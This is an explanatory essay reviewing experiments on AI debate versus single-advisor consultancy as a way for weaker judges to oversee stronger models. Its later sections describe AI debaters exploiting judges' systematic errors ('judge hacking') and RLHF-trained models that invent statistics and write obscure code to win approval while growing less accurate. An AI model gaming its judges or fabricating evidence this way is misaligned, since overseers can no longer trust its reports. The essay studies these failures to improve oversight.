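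The mistakes suggest why an opponent helped. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A minister whose AI cites eight favourable studies and omits the other twelve has the same problem. In a debate, the opponent has also read the story and can quote what the first debater left out. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a quarter of these debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. These percentages are rough because there were only about 25 mistakes of each kind.

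The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no clear benefit from debate. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. In the consultancies, judges did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87% right) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Its lies were clumsy, and judges who caught one had good reason to reject its answer, whereas an honest argument could still leave them in doubt. An opponent can add little if judges spot a single advisor's lies this easily.

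### More persuasive AI debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made their AI debaters more persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, then picked the one most likely to convince a judge. As the example of the AI with ten drafts showed, this kind of selection can make a convincing argument from a single advisor almost worthless as evidence.

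Twenty-one people made 953 judgements on 47 questions about QuALITY stories that they could not see. They were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In a separate test on 24 questions, judges who saw no arguments were wrong 40% of the time, so even the consultants helped. The researchers chose the 21 from a group of 30 for how well they explained their decisions and how often they agreed with one another, so these judges were probably better than average.

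In some debates, judges could ask questions after each round, but this did not make them more accurate. This is surprising, because they could ask about whatever they were unsure of. Perhaps a capable opponent already raises most of the objections that a judge would.

Khan and colleagues studied the effect of persuasiveness by having 20 versions of four AI models debate one another, mostly with AI judges, and rating each version by how often it won. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. A likely explanation is that selecting evidence helps both sides of a debate, but the honest side has better evidence to choose from and can point out what the other side has left out. When a dishonest consultant gets better at selecting evidence, there is no opponent to point out what it has left out.

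There is a little evidence that the same is true of human judges. When people judged debates between weaker models, they were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, where their accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But the questions were different, and the weaker models may have been worse at finding the right passages.

The quotes seem to have mattered a great deal. AI judges did worse when the debaters could argue but not quote. They did best when the debaters could only quote, which fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that the passages helped but the arguments didn't. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story and the judge would have no way to tell.

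So a debate over a hidden text may work largely as a search for evidence, since each side has a reason to find passages that weaken the other's case. This would help a minister in disputes about what a study found or what a contract requires, provided she can trust the quotes.

### When judges already have an opinion

Ministers often have views on a policy before they hear any advice. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people who also had prior views, 34 who accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The participants judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones, before and after talking to AI advisors run on GPT-4o, which could consult and cite reference sources.

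Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debate sessions and went from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancy sessions. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both the mainstream and sceptical groups. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% and raised the sceptical group's from 59.3% to 64.3%. Sceptics were still slightly more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but that difference could be chance.

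A judge's final agreement with the consultant was only weak evidence that the consultant was right. Judges ended up agreeing with it in about 84% of the sessions in which it argued for the truth and 63% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.3, so a judge's agreement should raise the probability that the consultant was right from 50% to only 57%. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the consultant argued against it.

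Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where they heard only one advisor. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so judges did worse after consultancy than if they had said 50% every time.

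Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than the human judges. Their accuracy may partly reflect what the models already knew about a heavily discussed subject.

### Debate without a text to quote

A minister will often have to judge claims that no single document can settle. The experiment closest to that situation, and the most recent, is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 507 human judges in five conditions. The debaters and consultants were instances of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model than GPT-4. They argued from their general knowledge, with no hidden story to quote, and the researchers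 told judges not to look anything up.

The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or had funded research into them and decided they were not viable. The correct answer was that it had banned them. Each person chose an answer, either read three rounds of debate or questioned a consultant for three rounds, and then chose again.

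| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before and after (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |

Debate raised accuracy by 16 points, an improvement that would rarely arise by chance. Consultancy barely changed accuracy but made people much more confident.

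The debate group did worse than guessing at first, though, so some of its improvement may be a return towards 50% after an unlucky start. After the debate, 53 of the 92 were right, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also easily be chance in groups this small.

The stronger evidence that debate helped is which people changed their minds. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched to the right one. Of the 38 who started with the right answer, only 4 (11%) gave it up. If people had just been guessing again, the two rates should have been similar. They were similar after consultancy with a single advisor, where 41% of those who started wrong switched and so did 44% of those who started right.

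Debate did not fully overcome people's existing beliefs. Each judge had also answered a question about the general topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Among the 45 judges in the debate condition who got this general question wrong, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, so more than half were still wrong even though one side had argued for the truth. Among those who got the general question right, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%.

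It is also unclear whether people learned anything they could use on other questions. When the final question was about another aspect of the same topic, 58.4% answered correctly, which is not reliably better than guessing. A minister would want a debate about one probation contract to help her judge the next.

Judges in this study did much worse than judges in the studies that used hidden stories, who scored 84% and 88%. The lack of verified quotes may explain some of the gap, since people had to decide which AI to believe about a fact they could not check. But the earlier studies also used trained or experienced judges, while most judges in this study saw a single debate. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

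### Several judges instead of one

A cabinet could have several members judge the same debate. Carro and colleagues estimated how well this would work by sorting 216 people who had already read debates into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met. When the majority decided, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the votes of more confident members counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest result for human judges in the study.

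Weighting votes by confidence led to 47 right decisions instead of 45, a difference that could easily be chance. Voting itself helped about as much as one would expect if judges made independent mistakes. About 59% of the individual judges in the experiments that supplied these groups were right after the debate, and the majority of three such judges would be right about 63% of the time. Under the same assumption, voting helps only if each judge is right more than half the time. If each were right only 43% of the time, the majority would be right only 40% of the time. A cabinet that cannot check its past decisions doesn't know whether its members are right more than half the time.

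After a debate, more confident judges were still more likely to be right. Judges whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with about 61% for everyone in the same pool. Khan and colleagues similarly found that combining several people's judgements on each question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A minister could therefore treat low confidence in a verdict as a reason to wait.

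People did not judge more accurately after discussing a debate with each other. In one condition, they read a debate and then discussed it online in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion helped a great deal with the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick because anyone who had solved it could show the others why the answer was right, but nobody in these groups could demonstrate that the United States had banned supersonic flights. Discussing a debate with two AI models did not reliably improve people's accuracy either.

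### When the judges are AIs

People cannot judge every debate that a developer might want to use in training, so researchers also test AI judges, with less encouraging results. In Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debates had less room to improve their accuracy than people's and more room to reduce it.

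Discussion among AI judges had mixed results. The researchers instructed some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one, then let them discuss the debate. When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges with a true belief abandoned the right answer 26% of the time, while outnumbered judges with a false belief adopted it 18% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree made it less accurate. But in seven-judge panels that mixed different models and backgrounds, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

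An earlier study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), tested AI judges on a wider range of problems, using nine sets of questions that included mathematics, logic, code and images. Overall, the judges did better with debate than with consultancy. When the debaters could see a text hidden from the judges, most judges also did better with debate than with no help, though not as well as when they read the text themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering directly. Answering directly is a harder baseline to beat than consultancy, because the adviser in consultancy is wrong half the time.

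A real advisor would normally recommend what it thinks is right, and Kenton and colleagues also tested this case. When a single advisor argued for the answer it would have chosen, the judge was about as convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, the judge was much better at noticing wrong answers but rejected more right ones. On questions with a hidden text, where the advisor chose correctly 88% of the time, judges got more answers right with the single advisor because they mostly followed its advice.

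Debate could still be valuable to someone with a good advisor. Suppose 85 of an AI's 100 recommendations are right, and a minister who hears a second AI argue against each one judges correctly 84% of the time. She approves about 71 right recommendations and 2 wrong ones, so 97% of what she approves is right, compared with 85% if she accepted everything. About half of the 26 she rejects are also right, so she should look at those again. If she judges correctly only 58% of the time, 89% of what she approves is right, which is barely better than accepting everything. Both calculations assume that she is as good at spotting the AI's wrong recommendations as at recognising its right ones. She may be worse at spotting the wrong ones, because the questions a capable AI gets wrong are likely to be hard.

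### How the results compare

The table gives the percentage of right answers with two advisors, with one, and with none. For the last two studies of human judges, the final column shows accuracy before the debate and before the consultancy.

| Study | Judges | Evidence | Debate | Consultancy | No advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 online workers | Whole story, for 90 seconds | No better than passages alone | Not tested | Lowest with the story alone |
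| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 people, who also debated | Verified quotes | 84% | 74% | About 50% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | The same pool | Verified quotes | 78% | 80% | About 50% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 selected judges | Verified quotes | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people with opposing views | Cited sources | 70% | 60% | 63% and 61% |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 people (debate), 80 (consultancy) | The debaters' word | 58% | 49% | 41% and 51% |
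| Kenton and colleagues | AI models | Verified quotes on some tasks | Better than consultancy | Worse than debate | Similar to debate when no text was hidden |

The studies largely agree that a judge does better with two capable advisors arguing opposite sides than with one who is as likely to be wrong as right. The main exception is the early test with GPT-4, where the two methods did about equally well. The studies disagree on whether debate always beats having no advisor. People were most accurate when the debaters could prove what the text said, although those experiments also had the most practised judges.

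## How can the wrong side still win a debate?

The wrong side won 16% of the debates between skilled people in Michael and colleagues' study, and 12% of those between AI models in Khan and colleagues'. It won some of these debates because the honest side failed to use evidence it had. A better opponent would prevent those wins. But a debater with the wrong answer can sometimes beat even a good opponent, by exploiting the judge's weaknesses or making an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

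### Rhetoric

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a debater's style can change the verdict. AI models debated who was guilty in four short detective stories. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. The judges had not read the story, and the debaters could interpret its facts but not invent any.

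The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's speeches in one of four ways. It made them longer, filled them with professional-sounding jargon, built them on a logical fallacy such as a false dilemma, or kept returning to the facts the side had chosen for its opening. The rewritten side was sometimes the one accusing the culprit and sometimes the other. Including the unaltered versions, there were 68 debates, and 369 people each judged one.

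On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won 67% of the debates in which its own speeches were manipulated and 50% of those in which its opponent's were, and the 8.6 points are half of that gap. The estimates for the four manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own, since only about 75 people saw each one.

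Before using a manipulated debate, Liu and colleagues tested it on six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they had the model rewrite it. The result therefore measures the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one judge, and ordinary jargon or padding may have less effect. But an AI could screen its own arguments the same way to win a debate.

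The unaltered debates also make the result harder to interpret. The first speaker won 71% of them, slightly more than it won with manipulated speeches, so the manipulations may have helped only the second speaker. The judges were right in only 37 of the 72 unaltered debates, about as often as by guessing. People who cannot tell which side is right have little except style to judge by. The same rhetoric might sway them less in a debate over a hidden text, where one side can quote a decisive passage.

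Suppose a judge is normally right in 80% of debates and rhetoric shifts her accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. If only the wrong side uses it, she is right in about 71% of debates, and if only the right side does, about 89%. If both use it, the effects might cancel out, but the study did not test this because it never manipulated both sides at once. A word limit is an easy way to control length, and it may be needed because critics in early trials for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) soon learned to win by writing more.

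Judges could not protect themselves by watching for manipulation. Afterwards, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed bias, compared with 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% could identify which side had used manipulation. They chose that side less often than other judges did (48% against 63%), but were no more likely to choose the right culprit. The manipulated side was right about half the time, so distrusting it caused about as many mistakes as it prevented. Experience of judging debates and familiarity with the particular trick did not help either.

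Some judges explained their verdicts. Those who relied on an inconsistency in somebody's account sided with the manipulated debater in 2 of 8 cases, compared with 119 of 188 for everyone else. Eight judges are too few to show whether looking for contradictions protects people. Their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%, which includes the 63% for everyone else. The researchers sorted the explanations into eight kinds, so one kind could easily stand out by chance. Every judge who cited an inconsistency had also read the same story, the easiest of the four. In it, a mother says her missing son left his packed lunch at home, but his friends have seen it in his locker at school.

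Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The difference may come from the stories rather than the order, because each story always had the same side speaking first, and the two in which the truthful side did so may have been easier to judge. A government that used debates could easily balance out any effect of order by showing half of the judges the speeches in the opposite order.

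### Flaws that nobody can find

The wrong side can win with an argument that its opponent cannot refute, and a word limit or a more careful judge would not help against this. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with human debaters and judges, and changed the rules to fix several problems. But they had no solution to obfuscated arguments, which dishonest debaters could often produce and which contained a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

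In the debate about how many primes there are below a million, Bob beat a false total by picking the half of the range where Alice's count was wrong. That works only if he knows which half is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where he does not know where the error is. Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime. But the test does not reveal the factors, and no publicly known method would find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

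Alice divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and says none contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but he can only guess which. He picks one, and Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges. If only one range contains a factor at each stage, Bob has a 1 in 10 chance of having picked correctly after one round and a 1 in 1,000 chance of having done so every time after three. A number this long would take hundreds of rounds. At the end the judge checks a single possible factor, finds it does not divide the number, and decides that Alice was right.

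Bob could tell the judge that the argument contains a mistake he cannot find, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. If the judge accepts this objection, she has to reject every long argument, and if she dismisses it, she will accept false arguments whenever they are complicated enough. With the prime number, Bob can avoid this problem by showing the judge the quick test, but strategic questions seldom have such a test.

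Suppose an AI's case for private probation contracts depends on a hundred small assumptions about staffing, local courts, housing and so on. A second AI has read about many similar schemes that failed and is fairly sure that something in the plan is wrong. If exactly one assumption is false and the second AI challenges one at random, it has a 99% chance of picking a true one. The first AI then defends that assumption well, and the minister judging the debate sees the second AI lose.

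Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that claim down in turn, and the process repeats until a person can check what is left. Alice scores points when Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she said, and more points the further off it was. She also scores if his estimates contradict each other, for example if he calls a claim 90% likely but his estimates for its parts imply it is only 50% likely.

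Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, all of them necessary. One is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one part is wrong and that each is 90% likely to be true, so the whole argument fails. To score, Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is badly wrong. Whichever part she picks is probably true, so his 90% is only 10 percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw again by splitting that part into ten, he can give each new part a 1% chance of being the false one, and he is off by only one point. Confusing Bob no longer helps Alice much, because he can express his doubt without locating the mistake.

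However, a dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. If all ten parts are true, he can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% probability of being true. He has then rejected a true conclusion, but each probability is off by only 10 points, so an honest Alice scores little. The rules cannot distinguish her from the Alice who is hiding a flaw, and they reject both arguments.

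An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is "stable", which means that small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. So if each supporting study has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most four times that chance of failing, or 8%, even if the mistakes tend to occur together. By contrast, an argument with fifty necessary steps, each 2% likely to be wrong, could be certain to fail, because it might always contain exactly one wrong step.

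A true argument must be stable to win, but an honest Bob can on average stop a false argument from earning much even if it is unstable. The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejecting arguments, including some correct ones that depend on many delicate steps. Mathematical proofs are like this, but people can check those by computer.

The guarantee has other conditions:

- An honest Alice must know the answer to every smaller claim that she might have to defend.
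- The person who checks the last claim must judge it correctly.
- The result holds on average over many questions, so the wrong side can still win a particular debate.
- Each step must have only a few parts, because every extra part multiplies the proof's limit on how much computing Bob may need by more than eight.

The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its method for constructing him requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces something similar. The mathematics is also easy to get wrong, and a 2026 revision corrected a mistake in how the first version defined stability.

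A minister can use this idea without the mathematics. She can ask a second AI how likely each of a plan's assumptions is to hold, instead of asking it to refute the plan. Many small doubts can then count against the plan even if the AI refutes none of the assumptions. She can also ask whether the whole plan would fail if any one assumption did. If so, she has reason to distrust it even without finding the weak point.

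### Critics who know no more than the judge

A second AI is also little use if it is no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using AI judges on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debates, a critic (another copy of the same model) then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. Neither debater had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

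The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with hearing only the proposer. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge had done some of its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Gain from the critic (points out of 100) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
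|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no reliable difference in the last two. In the first three, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. In the last two, they were about equally good. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen models fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

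This qualifies Leike's slogan that evaluation is easier than generation. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but in two pairings this did not help the judge at all. A minister's second AI has to be better than she is at spotting what is wrong with this kind of plan, not just good at criticism in general.

When the critic helped, it mostly did so by keeping judges from accepting wrong answers. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critics themselves more often agreed with a wrong answer than invented a fault in a right one. If that is true of critics in general, a critic's approval is weaker evidence than its objections.

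Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. Judges who saw only the answer and that first critique did as well as judges who also read the replies, and the two formats led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. One critique was enough because these judges had all the material and needed only to know where to look. In Michael and colleagues' study, by contrast, judges could not see the story and needed the debaters to keep quoting from it, and some went wrong because they stopped after one round.

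*When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers' own account of the work, describes a case of each kind. In one, a program had to build a tree, a branching diagram, with a given number of points and a given total. For each point, you count that point and all those below it, then add up the counts to get the total. The program refused totals smaller than the number of points, but that limit was too low. The critic gave the example of three points and a total of three. The top point counts 3 and the others at least 1 each, so the total can't be less than 5. Without the critic, the judge had accepted the program after testing it on the examples supplied, but it rejected the program after working through the critic's example.

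In the other case, a program worked for every positive whole number but gave the wrong output for 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote a table that seemed to check the objection, but the row for 0 referred to a special rule that the program did not contain. The judge then rejected the correct objection with high confidence.

A judge can take a critic's objection as evidence in itself, or use it as a pointer to something she can check. Suppose a minister thinks a plan is 50% likely to be right, and the critic objects to 80% of wrong plans and 40% of right ones. The objection alone should lower her confidence to 33%. Now suppose she checks each objection and confirms a serious flaw in 60% of all wrong plans and 5% of all right ones. A confirmed flaw should lower her confidence to about 8%. If the critic objects but she finds no serious flaw, her confidence should rise to 64%,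 because this happens with 35% of right plans and only 20% of wrong ones.

A confirmed flaw counts the same whoever pointed it out, so she does not need to know how reliable the critic is, as long as the objection leads to something she can check. If the critic says that private companies will not reduce reoffending, she can only take the critic's word for it. But if the critic says that the ministry has no way of working out which company caused a change in reoffending, she can ask her officials to show how they would calculate a payment.

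Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so the critic's advantage over the judge may not explain their success. All the judges were AI models, and the tasks involved programs and logic puzzles, which have definite answers. The researchers hope that critics can break vaguer questions into claims a judge can check, but they have not tested this.

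### Mistakes the judge makes every time

Even a checkable claim doesn't help if the judge checks it wrongly. Hilton and Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), treat systematic human error as a weak point of debate and consider how better rules might partly make up for it. Random errors are much less of a problem because repeating the check can correct them. If a judge gets 10% of simple checks wrong at random, asking her each question five times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to under 1%. But repeating a question doesn't help if she gets it wrong every time.

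A single mistaken belief held by the judge can let the wrong side win a debate. Suppose Alice gives the true number of primes below a million, 78,498, and answers every question honestly. The judge can correctly tell whether any number in that range is prime except 91, which she thinks is prime (it is 7 × 13). If Bob is dishonest and knows about this error, he can challenge the half containing 91 each time Alice divides the range. After about twenty rounds, only 91 is left. Alice says it is not prime, but the judge thinks it is, so Bob wins. The judge's accuracy on every other number did not help, because Bob chose which number she had to check.

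An AI can win a debate by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, which researchers call judge hacking. This makes a judge's average accuracy a poor guide to how well she will do against a capable opponent. Her performance depends on whether the debate can reach any question that she gets wrong. The prover-estimator rules are vulnerable to the same problem because they also end with a human judgement that has to be correct.

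An honest debater can sometimes correct the judge. Alice could point out that 7 × 13 is 91, and the judge could check the multiplication. This works when someone can demonstrate the error, but it is less likely to change a minister's belief that private companies are always more efficient than public services. An AI that knew about this belief could steer any argument about probation towards efficiency, and its opponent could not disprove the belief with a short calculation.

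According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that a jury could reduce this risk if its members are different enough. A majority vote does not correct an error that the jurors share.

Suppose a debate can end at any of a million simple questions, and each juror gets 1% of them, or 10,000, wrong. If the jurors' errors are independent, a majority of three will be wrong on about 300 questions. The average error rate is much lower, but a dishonest debater needs only one of those questions to win. With five jurors, about ten such questions remain, and with seven, there is less than one on average.

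The result is different when jurors share errors. If everyone gets the same 1,000 questions wrong, a jury of any size will get them wrong too. In Carro and colleagues' study, larger panels of identical AI judges likewise failed to correct a false belief that most of them shared. Seven ministers from one party may have many false beliefs in common. To protect itself from judge hacking, a cabinet would do better to choose jurors who disagree about the subject than to add more who think alike. It would also need another safeguard against mistakes that nearly everyone makes, because a diverse jury will not catch them.

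Even a judge who checks every claim correctly can reach the wrong conclusion, because she still has to combine the claims. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that existing methods such as debate may fail on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. Suppose an AI cites five favourable studies of payment by results, all based on the same police figures. Together they may provide little more evidence than one would. The AI describes each study accurately, so checking them one at a time reveals nothing wrong. An opposing AI can point out that the studies share their data, but the minister still has to decide how much to discount them, and the two AIs will probably give her different answers.

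## Does training an AI to win approval make its wrong arguments harder to spot?

When developers train a model on people's approval, errors that the judges notice become rarer because they lower the model's reward. Errors that the judges miss are not penalized and may persist or become more common, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly the ones the judges are worst at spotting. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever wins approval.

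### How approval can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose a judge rates an AI's policy recommendations in batches of 100, and approves 90% of the right ones. The wrong ones contain either arithmetic mistakes, which she always notices, or invented studies, which she never does. The numbers of recommendations might change like this during training:

| Stage | Right | Wrong, with bad arithmetic | Wrong, with invented studies | Approved | Share of approved ones that are right |
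|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 30 | 10 | 64 | 84% |
| Middle | 80 | 0 | 20 | 92 | 78% |
| End | 50 | 0 | 50 | 95 | 47% |

At first, the AI learns to avoid bad arithmetic. It mostly replaces recommendations based on bad arithmetic with right ones, so accuracy and approval both rise. But the judge now accepts every wrong recommendation, up from a quarter at the start, and her likelihood ratio has fallen from 3.6 to 0.9. Her approval is no longer evidence for a recommendation, even though the AI has improved.

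After that, more training makes the AI less accurate. An invented study wins approval every time, while a right recommendation wins it only 90% of the time, so the AI learns to invent more studies. Accuracy falls from 80% to 50% while approval creeps up to 95%. Someone who saw only the approval figures would think the AI had improved throughout. A developer who knew the right answers could stop training before accuracy fell, but nobody has a list of right answers for strategic advice.

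Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. People are too slow to rate every answer, so developers usually train a reward model to imitate their ratings, and the AI learns from that model. The reward model has its own errors as well as the people's. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that people can often see when an AI has exploited an error that only the reward model makes. For example, one model learned to write summaries that scored well but were barely readable. Errors that the reward model shares with people are more dangerous, because people don't notice when the AI exploits them.

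### A test with people

Wen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B to answer two-option questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder-7B to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after the training, without being told which were which.

Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes to read the passage and the model's argument. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

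For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one imitating people's judgements of arguments about similar questions and the other the general preferences of people who compare chatbots online. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

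| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' answers after the training, but the models were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than chance. If half of the answers were right, people accepted wrong answers 17 percentage points more often than right ones, so their approval was evidence against an answer. Before the training, they had accepted right answers 14 points more often than wrong ones.

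Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, though they had not become careless. On the reading questions they used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after it.

Before the training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. Some supported one option at the start and the other at the end. After the training, the arguments were more consistent, and the evidence the model invented was more relevant. The model convinced one evaluator with statistics it had made up.

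The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so people had to rely on their tests instead of following the logic. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

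When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct answers, the models answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than the additional training, caused the problem.

### How realistic was the training?

The strongest criticism of this experiment is that the models for the reading questions were not given the full stories. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were given none of the story, so they could only reward an argument for sounding good. The model that answered the questions was given only the beginning of each story, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from that part. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training,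 the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave the whole story to both models, used the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Training now raised its accuracy from 49% to 72% as its reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near 50%, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues tested only the general reward and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often the corrected model's wrong answers would mislead people. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. The model saw incomplete descriptions of about a third of the problems, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read.

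Wen's team replied that the missing information was deliberate, because people often have no time to check a long text. But the original paper did not mention it, and Chandna and colleagues consider it a bug. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The reading results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF on questions that a model can answer. They are better evidence about cases where the AI can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, since training can then improve little except the argument. Strategic advice may be such a case. An AI may have no good way to predict what private probation contracts will do, and the people who rate its advice may have no way to check.

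### Rewarding the AI for beating an opponent

One possible remedy is to add a critic that earns a reward for exposing errors the judge would otherwise miss. Training takes thousands of verdicts, so researchers have mostly tested this with AI judges.

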